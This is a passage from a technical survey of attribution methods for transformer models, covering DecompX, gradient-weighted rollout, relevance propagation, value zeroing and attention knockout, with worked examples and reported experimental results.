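$$z_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^{h}\, x_{j\leftarrow k}\, W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

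The residual connection then adds $x_{i\leftarrow k}$, and normalization follows the same rule as before. No rollout is needed because the vectors already record where their content came from.

DecompX also includes the feed-forward network. If an activation function $g$ receives the total input $\zeta = \sum_k \zeta_k$, DecompX replaces it with a straight line through the origin and the point the model reached:

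$$g(\zeta) = \sum_k \theta\,\zeta_k \quad \text{with} \quad \theta = \frac{g(\zeta)}{\zeta}$$

The parts then sum to the correct output, but they don't necessarily reflect what the model would do without each token. For example, the common function ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. If "key" contributes 5 and "cabinets" contributes −6, the total is −1, so the output is 0 and both words get zero credit. Without "cabinets", the output would have been 5.

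The learned constants don't come from any token, so DecompX divides each one among the tokens, giving more to those whose vectors have a larger absolute dot product with it. It then carries the vectors through the classifier, so each token gets a positive or negative score for each class. In one example from a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, earlier methods highlighted the words "or bolted", which mattered for "contradiction" but not for the predicted class, "entailment".

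In their ablation tests, Modarressi and colleagues found that leaving out the classifier hurt the explanations more than leaving out the feed-forward networks or the constants. Between otherwise similar versions, carrying vectors instead of numbers also helped. However, DecompX stores a vector for each pairing of a position with an input token, which is a million vectors per layer for a text of 1,000 tokens.

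### Weighting rollout by gradients

Gradients can also tie a map to a particular output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class score $y$ with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

$$\bar{A}^{l} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{l,h}} \odot A^{l,h}\right)^{+}$$

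The relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it from the bottom up:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{l} R$$

The first term represents the residual connection, and the second adds attention's contribution. This is rollout without the halving, so the rows of the resulting matrix need not sum to 1. For a classifier, the CLS row gives the scores of the input tokens.

The gradient estimates how much the class score would change if an attention weight changed slightly. It is small when a token's value vector contributes little to the class, so a typical sink gets a lower score. It also differs between classes, so each class gets its own map. The method extends to models that combine text with images. The 2020 version of the method multiplied the gradients by relevance scores instead of attention weights.

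Chefer and colleagues objected that plain rollout doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, so scores accumulate where they should cancel. Dropping the negative products restricts the map to links that support the class. It also prevents two links that each lower the class score from multiplying to a positive number in the matrix product and appearing to support the class.

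The disadvantage of clipping is that opposing heads no longer cancel. If one head's product for "key" is 0.3 and another's is −0.3, their effects cancel to a first approximation, but the average after clipping is 0.15.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), first developed for image networks, works backwards from the output. It starts with the score of one class or token and divides it among the inputs to each layer in proportion to what they contributed. For a linear step with weights $W$, an input $x_i$ receives

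$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\,R(y_j)$$

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to an output of 4, their relevance scores are 6 and −2. In a linear network, these scores match the effect of removing each input.

Attention needs additional rules because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. Later papers call this version CP-LRP. Like rollout, it does not count a token's effect on where other tokens attend.

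Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, set out to include that effect. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explain that AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. Half the relevance of a head's output $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ goes to the values and half to the attention weights. With $p$ for the entries of a vector, a weight receives

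$$R(a_{ij}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_p \frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{o_{ip}}\,R(o_{ip})$$

The method then passes relevance back through the softmax to the attention scores $s_{ij}$ using the slope of the softmax at the current scores:

$$R(s_{ij}) = s_{ij}\left(R(a_{ij}) - a_{ij}\sum_m R(a_{im})\right)$$

A final step splits this equally between the query and the key. The softmax step does not preserve the total relevance. If all scores are zero, for example, the softmax still produces equal positive weights, but every score receives zero relevance. Arras and colleagues justify this by treating the equal weights as a built-in constant that no token is responsible for.

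*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) still uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens in models that combine text with other kinds of input. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encoding and so lose some of the relevance.

### Problems with the product and softmax rules

An explanation method is implementation invariant if it gives the same result for any two networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rule lacks this property, using an example that multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24.

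| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Each multiplication splits the relevance in half, so the number multiplied last gets the most. Setting any of the three numbers to zero reduces the output by the full 24, whatever the order.

The internal steps of these networks differ only in how the multiplications are grouped. That is a poor reason to call one number twice as important as another, even if networks with different internal steps arguably deserve different explanations in general.

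You et al. also tested two image classifiers that used attention without a softmax. The classifiers had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. The softmax in ordinary attention prevents this particular regrouping, so the experiment doesn't show how large the problem is in standard transformers.

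They then compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP, which bypasses the softmax, with leave-one-out scores. These resemble blank-out scores but remove the token instead of replacing it. In a BERT model classifying short film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. The improvement came mainly from the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, the correlation was 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.26 for CP-LRP.

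Leave-one-out scores measure a token's total effect, including any change in attention weights. CP-LRP ignores that change but matched the scores better than AttnLRP did on the short reviews. This suggests that AttnLRP estimates the change inaccurately, rather than that the change is unimportant. AttnLRP bases its estimate on a slope, which describes small changes, and removing a token can be a large change. However, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP when You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively from the short reviews, so the result also depends on the test.

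### Tracing routes in decoders

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) use ALTI's scores to find the parts of a decoder that matter for a prediction. They represent the decoder as a graph with a node for each position after each attention step and each feed-forward step, and with edges for attention heads, feed-forward networks and residual connections.

The search starts from the final vector at the last position. It scores each vector that was added to form that one, keeps those above a chosen threshold, and repeats the process at the nodes they came from. This produces a smaller graph of the main routes rather than one score per input token. The search doesn't multiply scores across layers, so an edge only has to matter to the node directly above it.

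One test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The routes included most of the heads that earlier researchers had found by activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another. They also included general-purpose heads, such as those that attend to the previous token. Ferrando and Voita filtered these out by comparing the routes with those for sentences containing three different names.

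The search took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching, and it needs no matched pairs of sentences. However, *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both approaches, notes that information flow routes tend to find more generic components and larger graphs.

The speed let Ferrando and Voita study ordinary text in Llama 2 7B. Heads that drew mainly on the previous token were among the most important in their layers. Some heads that mattered little on general web text became important for code or addition. In most layers, attention and the feed-forward networks added almost nothing to the first period in a text, and for later tokens it functioned much like the opening marker, a typical attention sink. This happened even when the period was part of an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

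The scores measure contributions to the final vector rather than to a particular word, so the routes that explain why the model favored "Mary" are the same as those that explain why it rejected "John". A related method, ALTI-Logit, divides the score of one chosen word. According to Arras and colleagues, it traces the attention contributions back to the input tokens but leaves each feed-forward network's contribution at the position being predicted.

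### What a decomposition holds fixed

All these methods decompose what the model computed in an ordinary run, without changing anything in it. To do this, most hold the attention weights and the normalization standard deviations at their observed values. DecompX also fixes the slope of each activation function. AttnLRP and gradient-weighted rollout use slopes to estimate the effects of changes, but they don't rerun the model with those changes.

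In the earlier example, "key" and "cabinets" each had a weight of 0.5 and the output was (3, 3). Subtracting the contribution of "cabinets" leaves (6, 2), the same output the head would produce if the value vector for "cabinets" were set to zero. But if the head could not attend to "cabinets", the softmax would give "key" a weight of 1 and the output would be (12, 4). No division of (3, 3) between the two words gives (12, 4), because that output depends on a weight the model did not use in the original run.

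## Value zeroing

Value zeroing removes one token's content from one layer and recomputes the rest of that layer, so the change also affects the outputs of the normalization and the feed-forward network. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced the method in 2023 and tested it mainly on BERT.

### How the score is computed

For a layer $l$ and a token $j$, the procedure has four steps:

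1. Run the model normally and keep the layer's inputs, attention weights and outputs.
2. Set the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head of the layer.
3. Recompute the layer's output at every position, leaving all queries, keys and attention weights unchanged.
4. At each position $i$, measure the cosine distance between the old output and the new one.

With values zeroed for token $j$, the vector halfway through the layer becomes

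$$z_i^{l,\neg j} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h}\sum_{k \ne j} a_{ik}^{l,h}\, v_k^{l,h}\, W_O^{l,h}$$

The other tokens' weights are not rescaled, so in each head they now sum to $1 - a_{ij}^{l,h}$. The rest of the layer turns this vector into a new output $x_i^{l,\neg j}$, and the score is

$$C_{ij}^{l} = 1 - \cos\left(x_i^{l,\neg j},\, x_i^{l}\right)$$

The cosine distance between the old and new outputs is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Repeating the procedure for every token fills a matrix, whose rows are then each scaled to sum to 1.

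In the earlier example, "key" contributed (6, 2) to a head's output and "cabinets" contributed (−3, 1), for a total of (3, 3). If we ignore the rest of the layer, zeroing "key" leaves (−3, 1), at a distance of 1.45 from the original total, and zeroing "cabinets" leaves (6, 2), at a distance of 0.11. After scaling, "key" gets 93% and "cabinets" gets 7%. "Cabinets" got 33% under the norm-based score and 0% under ALTI.

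### Why the attention weights stay fixed

Deleting or masking an input token can also shift attention among the remaining tokens. A blog post about value zeroing gives the example of a sentiment classifier reading "The movie is great. I really liked it." The classifier attends mostly to "great", but masking that word leaves its confidence unchanged because its attention shifts to "liked". A removal test would then count against any explanation that highlights "great", even if the model relied on that word in the original run.

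Value zeroing avoids this shift. The token keeps its share of attention and its own vector on the residual path, but it passes no content to other positions. The result describes how the layer mixed information in the original run, while the removal test measures what the model would do without the word. Masking attention before the softmax would give different numbers from both.

### Computing cost

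Computing a full set of scores for $n$ tokens and $L$ layers requires $nL$ layer recomputations, about as much work as $n$ extra runs of the model. A 20-token sentence in a 12-layer BERT requires 240 layer recomputations.

Value zeroing takes less computation if only one output position matters. Since the attention weights don't change, each token's contribution can be subtracted from that position's vector. The feed-forward network then processes $n$ altered versions of one vector, as many vectors as in a normal run. Rollout removes most of this saving because it needs every row of the matrices in the lower layers.

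Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, timed an existing implementation on film reviews. With Llama 3.1 8B, value zeroing took 45.2 seconds per review, compared with 0.31 seconds for reading off the attention weights.

### The 2023 tests on BERT

The original tests used sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one version is grammatical. In the 4,276 selected examples, a single cue word determines whether a hidden word should be singular or plural. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", the cue "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". The model was BERT-base, tested both as pretrained and after fine-tuning on half the examples, with the other half kept for testing. It chose the right word 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after.

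The first test measured what share of the blank's score went to the cue word in each layer. Value zeroing gave the cue a larger share than the other context-mixing scores did, while raw attention did worse than random scores. Value zeroing had the same advantage in two related models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Replacing cosine distance with Euclidean or rank-based distance produced the same pattern in BERT.

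An accurate model must use the cue somewhere, since no other word settles the answer, but it need not draw on the cue's own position in every layer, because other positions may already hold the same information. A method can also do well on this test without tracing any transfer between positions. For example, *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) scores each token by multiplying the length of its input embedding by the score that the model's output layer gives the correct word at that token's position. On the same kind of BLiMP examples, these scores aligned with the cue better than value zeroing did in almost every layer of a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

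The second test asked whether layers with high cue scores also represent grammatical number well. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to read singular or plural from the blank's vector in each layer. They measured its success by compression:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{MDL}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $K$ is the number of classes (two), and MDL is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe. Random guessing gives 1, and higher values are better. In the fine-tuned model, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9, where value zeroing also gave the cue more weight.

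The third test compared each method's scores for the input tokens with blank-out scores. The researchers used rollout to combine the layers' scores into one score per input token. The table gives the rank correlations for the second and third tests.

| Method | Probing, pretrained | Probing, fine-tuned | Blank-out, pretrained | Blank-out, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
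| Norm-based | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norm-based, with residual and normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The probing correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the reported probing performance rises steadily from layer to layer. A rank correlation with a steadily rising quantity is the same as a rank correlation with the layer number, so the correlation of 0.65 mostly shows that value zeroing gives the cue more weight in later layers. A better comparison would be with the increase in compression at each layer, because a layer's mixing should affect what that layer adds. The jumps at layers 4 and 9 are more direct evidence of agreement.

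For the same reason, the test is unfair to gradient-based scores, whose correlations ranged from −0.77 to −1.00. These scores measure how much the prediction depends on each position's vector in a given layer. Once the blank's vector holds the number information, the cue's position should matter less, so an accurate method would show a falling score.

The blank-out test is closer to a test of faithfulness. Value zeroing had the highest correlation with it, but at about 0.3, the two rankings still differ greatly. The correlation for rolled-out attention weights was slightly negative, although it had reached 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small encoder.

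In one example, "The pictures of some hat [blank] scaring Marcus", blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of "were" by 0.99. Value zeroing also ranked "pictures" first, whereas gradient-based methods tended to favor "hat" and attention-based scores favored the CLS token.

### An intervention in each layer, joined by rollout

The scores in the blank-out test combine an intervention with an approximation. Value zeroing changes one layer and measures that layer's output, without running the remaining layers to see whether the prediction changes. Rollout then combines the scores from each layer, so the final score depends on rollout's assumptions about how information passes from one layer to the next.

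The residual connection carries the same vector in both runs, so $C_{ii}$ reflects only a token's contribution to itself through attention. A strong residual path makes all the distances in a row smaller, but scaling the row to sum to 1 removes this effect. Multiplying the scaled matrices therefore leaves out the residual path, while adding the identity matrix to include it brings back the problem of choosing λ.

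Value zeroing combined with rollout also failed a later test. Abbasi and his co-authors applied it to a BERT classifier of short film reviews, masked the tokens it ranked highest, and concluded that the scores were not faithful to the model's decisions. They suspected that both rollout and removing one token at a time contributed, but they did not test the two separately.

The single-layer matrices don't depend on rollout. The *value zeroing* post shows them for RoBERTa on the sentence "Either you win the game or you [blank] the game". In the first two layers, tokens mix mostly with their neighbors, and "either" exchanges information with "or". Layers 4 to 7 link matching words in the two halves, such as "win" and the blank. In layers 9 to 11, many positions take information from "win" and "or", and the last layer shows hardly any mixing between positions. These patterns are plausible, but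 the example includes no independent check on them.

### Is zero a neutral substitute?

Setting a token's value vector to zero can remove more than what is specific to that token. In BERT, it also removes a share $a_{ij}$ of the constant bias $b_V$, which otherwise adds the same vector to a head's output whatever the head attends to. A heavily attended token can therefore get a positive score even if it contributes nothing of its own. Replacing its value vector with an average one would avoid this.

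However, value vectors near zero also occur without intervention, often at attention sinks. The evidence from related interventions is mixed. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that zeroing weights in Gemma 3 1B had nearly the same effect as replacing them with their overall average. But that average was tiny compared with the weights, and the average value vector may not be similarly small.

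*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared zeroing parts of a model with replacing them by states from a run on another input. Gradient-based methods that identified important parts well under replacement did much worse under zeroing. This shows that the choice of substitute can change which explanation looks best, though neither experiment zeroed value vectors alone.

### Changes that cosine distance misjudges

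Cosine distance treats all directions in a vector alike, whether or not the output depends on them. Suppose the final vector at a verb's position is (4, 1), and the model predicts a singular verb whenever the second entry is positive. Zeroing the value vector for "key" changes the final vector to (4, −1), which flips the prediction but gives a cosine distance of only 0.12. Zeroing the one for "cabinets" changes it to (−4, 1), which leaves the prediction unchanged but gives a distance of 1.88.

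Cosine distance also ignores changes in a vector's length. This matters little in BERT because each layer ends by rescaling its output. Most current models don't rescale the residual path, so later layers can more easily change the direction of a vector that has only been shortened, even though its cosine distance from the original is zero.

Like blank-out scores, value zeroing can underestimate the influence of tokens that carry the same information. Abbasi and colleagues give the example "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", in which "mediocre" and "bad" overlap. Keeping the attention weights fixed doesn't solve this, because the other word's contribution is still in the sum. If the residual path supplies (4, 0) and each word adds (0, 4), the total is (4, 8). Zeroing one word gives a distance of 0.05, but zeroing both gives 0.55. Testing groups of tokens would reveal the overlap, but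 the number of possible groups doubles with each additional token.

### Speech, translation and large decoders

In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) applied value zeroing to groups of positions. A speech model divides audio into short frames, about 19 per word in their data, and they zeroed all of a word's frames together. They used 1,000 French recordings in which a cue word determines the spelling of a homophone. For instance, "livre" and "livres" sound the same, so a model has to infer the plural from "les".

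In XLSR-53, a speech encoder, the sound of the cue contributed most in the middle layers. In Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder model, the written cue in the text produced so far contributed much more than the sound. To check this, the researchers silenced the spoken cue, which greatly reduced the encoders' confidence in the correct spelling but barely affected Whisper's. Blanking out the written cue greatly reduced Whisper's confidence. These tests support the value zeroing results for both kinds of model, although norm-based scores gave largely the same results.

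Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, took attribution maps from existing models and fed them into the attention of a new model during training. They averaged the value zeroing scores over layers instead of using rollout. Of the eight methods they tried, value zeroing gave the most useful maps from mBART, a multilingual model. For French to English, these maps raised the new model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 27.1 to 63.0, compared with 59.7 for attention maps.

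Such large gains were possible because the researchers computed the maps using the reference translation, so the maps contained information about the correct answer. The experiment shows that value zeroing captures useful links between source and target words, but not that mBART relied on those links.

Huang and Chan tested value zeroing on large decoders with Inseq, an open-source library that can take the scores from chosen layers or combine them across layers. They removed tokens in order of score, highest first, and recorded how often the predicted class changed. Averaged over three classification datasets, the area under the resulting curve for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.286 with value zeroing, 0.276 with the last layer's attention weights and 0.231 with random scores. For Mistral 7B, attention weights did better than value zeroing, at 0.302 to 0.283. Value zeroing therefore gave a small improvement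 over attention weights in one model and none in the other, despite requiring more computation.

Another test blanks out tokens at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen and the same expected number blanked out for every method. A higher test result means a larger change in the output. With Llama 3.1 70B, value zeroing averaged 0.378 over five datasets, almost the same as random token scores at 0.377, while attention weights reached 0.416.

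In a variant of this test, Huang and Chan held the attention weights at their values from the original run, as value zeroing does. On Llama 3.1 8B, value zeroing then had the highest average of the nine methods, 0.532, compared with 0.466 for random scores. It had scored slightly below random on the same model when the weights could change. This suggests that value zeroing can identify the content the model used under its original attention pattern but still predict poorly what happens when that pattern changes. On Mistral 7B, however, value zeroing scored only slightly above random even with the weights fixed, at 0.609 compared with 0.602.

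## Attention knockout

Attention knockout prevents chosen tokens from attending to other chosen tokens and measures how the model's answer changes. Unlike value zeroing, it changes the attention weights themselves, and the effects carry through to the prediction. Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced the method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). It was inspired by genetics, where researchers disable a gene to learn what it does.

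### The procedure

An edge is the link through which one position attends to another in a given layer. To cut the edge from position $i$ to position $j$, the researcher adds a mask to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im} + M_{im})}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention score, and $M_{ij}$ is minus infinity for blocked edges and zero for all others. As with the causal mask, this makes the attention weight of each blocked edge exactly zero.

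Geva and colleagues cut the chosen edges in every head of several consecutive layers, known as a window. They leave everything else alone, so later layers compute their queries, keys and values from the altered vectors. They then report the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

$$\frac{p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

A fall from 0.80 to 0.32, for example, is a change of −60%. Moving the window through the network one layer at a time gives a curve showing the depth at which the edges matter. With 48 layers and three groups of tokens to block, this takes 144 extra runs per prompt.

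### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

The original experiment used statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation. Geva and colleagues tested a 48-layer GPT-2 from 2019 and the 28-layer GPT-J from 2021, using about 1,200 statements that each model completed correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to one group of words at a time, across windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

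In the middle and upper layers, blocking the last position's attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the relation words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and the subject later, regardless of their order in the statement.

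In GPT-2, the researchers also let the last position attend to only one of the subject's tokens. The model usually still made the same prediction if this was the subject's last token. Otherwise, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This is consistent with the causal mask, which lets only the last token of a name attend to the whole name.

A knockout shows that an edge matters but not what information passes along it. Geva and colleagues therefore converted the attention output at the last position into a score for every word in the vocabulary. In 68% of GPT-2's statements, the attention output of at least one layer ranked the model's answer first. When they blocked attention to the subject, that share fell to 30%. They concluded that early feed-forward networks add facts about the subject to its last token, and that attention in the upper layers then extracts the fact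 that fits the relation.

### Why researchers block several layers at once

Blocking an edge in one layer often has little effect because of the residual connection. If the last position can't attend to the subject in layer 20, the subject's vector is still available in layer 21. The last position may also have attended to the subject in layer 19 and carried the information forward on its own residual path.

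Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 21 layers. Information about the relation still arrived before information about the subject, and wider windows produced larger falls. However, blocking the relation words in a single layer of GPT-2 had no noticeable effect, perhaps because the model processes the relation over several layers. *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) likewise found that information bypassed narrow windows in video question-answering models.

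A wide window makes it harder to tell which layers matter. If only layer 24 matters, every nine-layer window centered on layers 20 to 28 includes it, so the curve shows a broad dip. The same window also covers a larger share of a shallower network. Nine layers are 19% of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL but 28% of a 32-layer model.

Researchers handle this trade-off in different ways. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses both single layers and wider windows. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) uses three-layer windows and reports that other widths gave similar results. Researchers can also block an edge in all layers, which tests whether the direct link matters at all but doesn't show which layers it matters in.

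### Where the blocked weight goes

Because a token's attention weights must sum to 1, blocking some edges raises the weights on the others. Let $B$ be the set of blocked positions and $\beta$ the total weight they had in the original run. Their scores drop out of the softmax's denominator, which leaves a fraction $1-\beta$ of its original value. Each surviving weight therefore becomes

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \notin B}\exp(s_{im})} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-\beta}$$

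Blocking 5% of the attention weight raises the other weights by about 5%, but blocking 90% makes them ten times as large. The formula is exact in the first blocked layer, but in later layers the attention scores themselves may also have changed.

The effect on a head's output follows directly. Let $\bar{v}_B$ be the weighted average of the blocked value vectors and $\bar{v}_S$ that of the surviving ones. The original average is $\beta \bar{v}_B + (1-\beta)\bar{v}_S$, and knockout changes it to $\bar{v}_S$. The changes under the two interventions are

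$$\Delta_{\text{zeroing}} = -\beta\,\bar{v}_B \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{knockout}} = -\beta\,\bar{v}_B + \beta\,\bar{v}_S$$

Attention knockout and value zeroing both remove the blocked tokens' content, but knockout also increases the contributions of the remaining tokens. Geva and colleagues describe value zeroing as having effectively the same blocking effect as knockout. This is a fair approximation when the blocked tokens' total attention weight, $\beta$, is small, but it fails when they have most of the weight.

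### How an empty token can look important

Suppose a head at the last position gives a weight of 0.7 to an attention sink, 0.2 to the subject and 0.1 to another word. Blocking the sink divides the other two weights by 0.3, which raises them to 0.667 and 0.333. Zeroing the sink's value vector leaves them at 0.2 and 0.1.

Now suppose the sink's value vector is already zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes something close to this for the first token in many models. Suppose also that each unit of weight on the subject adds 3 to the correct answer's score and each unit on the other word subtracts 12. The head contributes 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.6 in the original run. The table shows how each intervention changes this contribution.

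| Token | Attention weight | Effect per unit of weight | Change from value zeroing | Change from knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Subject | 0.2 | +3 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Other word | 0.1 | −12 | +1.2 | +1.27 |

Blocking the sink does more harm than blocking the subject, even though the sink adds nothing to the output. The attention weight on the sink kept the head from putting more weight on the misleading word. If the model were choosing between two answers and favored the correct one by 1 logit, blocking the sink would cut that answer's probability from 0.73 to 0.40. This drop doesn't mean that the sink supplied evidence for the answer.

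Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derive a general version of this calculation. Let $G_j$ be the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the weight on token $j$, and let $\bar{G}$ be the average of these gradients, weighted by attention. The fall in the score is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in B} a_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1-\beta}$$

For the sink in the example, this gives 0.7 × (0 + 0.6) / 0.3 = 1.4, which is exact because the example is linear. The effect of blocking a token depends on how that token compares with the head's average, so a token with no effect of its own can get a high score when the average is negative.

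Wahba and colleagues use the formula to rank heads in models that combine images and text, because running a separate knockout for each head and each generated word would be too slow. One of their models, LLaVA-1.5, has 1,024 heads.

In the original experiment, blocking the first token also usually lowered the answer's probability substantially, whatever that token was. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%, rather than 60%. Blocking the relation words in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J lowered it by less than 5%, rather than about 20%. The peaks stayed in the same order, so the main finding still held, but part of the original effect came from blocking the first token.

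The first token probably did not supply the answer. When the last position could attend only to the first token, the attention output almost never ranked the answer first. But in statements that begin with the subject, the first token is also part of the subject's name, so some of the extra drop may come from losing information about the subject.

Moving a sink's attention weight elsewhere doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports moving this weight to other image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy stayed about the same, although agreement with the original outputs fell to between 0.89 and 0.97.

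### Relay tokens

Blocking the answer position from attending to a word measures only the effect of attending to it directly. The answer position may still get the word's information through relay tokens, which are other tokens that attended to the word in earlier layers. In "Beats Music is owned by", "owned" might attend to "Music" in one layer, and "by" might attend to "owned" in the next. Blocking "by" from attending to "Music" in every layer would leave this route open.

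In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) compared the direct read with a word's full effect. The prompt contained the statement "My dog's name is Pepper", a question asking for the name, and the start of the answer, "Your dog's name is". A second version used "Rocky" instead. Jumle used activation patching to copy the internal state at the name's position from the "Pepper" run into the "Rocky" run. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this recovered the whole difference between the two runs, a score of 1.00.

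Blocking attention from the answer position to the name removed 59% of the benefit of having the name in the prompt, and only when the window covered the last five layers. Jumle attributes the rest to relay tokens. Patching still recovered the full benefit until the last few layers, so the relay tokens probably also attend to the name late in the network.

The exact split is uncertain because the experiment used only seven facts. The 95% confidence interval for the knockout result runs from 0.41 to 0.81. Relays may also matter less in other models. In the name-copying experiments on Qwen3-8B described earlier, the words between the name and the answer mostly did not store the name.

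Preventing all later positions from attending to a source also blocks the indirect routes through relay tokens at those positions. *Back to the Question* (2026) does this in layers 9 to 17 to study how irrelevant images mislead a model. In one condition, none of the text after the last image can attend to the irrelevant images. The study counts the wrong answers the block corrects separately from the right answers it spoils, because the two could cancel out in the overall accuracy.

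### Controls

Blocking an edge puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so its answer might change simply because the computation was disturbed. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) acknowledges this, but argues that effects confined to particular layers point to specific missing information. Researchers commonly test only prompts that the model answers correctly, which adds to the problem because any disturbance can then only lower accuracy. They therefore compare the effect of blocking the edges of interest with the effect of blocking other edges.

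In a well-controlled experiment, *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studies Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a short name and a description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token placed before both. The researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, and a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the correct name in 66.9% of 320 cases.

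When Khan and colleagues blocked each marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28, this rate fell to 16.2%. Blocking the markers from attending to the question, the other options or the text had no effect. With the names in their proper places, accuracy stayed at 90%, so the block had not damaged the model in general. They chose the layers using two sets of questions, and on two other sets the rate fell from 75.0% to 19.4%.

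They also compared knockout with attention weights. In this model, blocking tended to have a larger effect in layers where the markers attended more to the names, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Across individual heads the correlation was only 0.01, so attention weights were useful for identifying the layers where blocking mattered but not the heads.

Another version of Laya, trained on examples with altered names, followed the misplaced name in only 11.2% of cases. Blocking the names lowered this rate to 4.7%, while blocking the descriptions instead raised it to more than 55%. The model still used the names, but the descriptions usually outweighed them. A knockout can therefore have a small effect because another source dominates, even when the blocked edge carries relevant information.

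Some studies block edges in only a few heads and compare these heads with random ones. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, used questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese speaker, a Caucasian American speaker, or either one for a talk on feng shui. They measured how much including the culturally related person shifted the model away from answering "either".

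In eight models, the researchers found two or three heads whose edges from the related person to the cultural item contributed to this shift. Blocking those edges weakened the shift by 9% to 23%. In the four instruction-tuned models, blocking the same heads' edges from the unrelated person strengthened it by 5% to 6%. When the researchers blocked the related person's edges in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, none of 400 trials matched the effect of the selected heads.

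Floro and Benedetto regard the 9% to 23% as a lower limit on these heads' involvement, partly because later layers can compensate for a missing contribution. But knockout increases the weight on other tokens, which can enlarge or hide an effect, so the figure is not a strict lower limit.

### Video, audio and images

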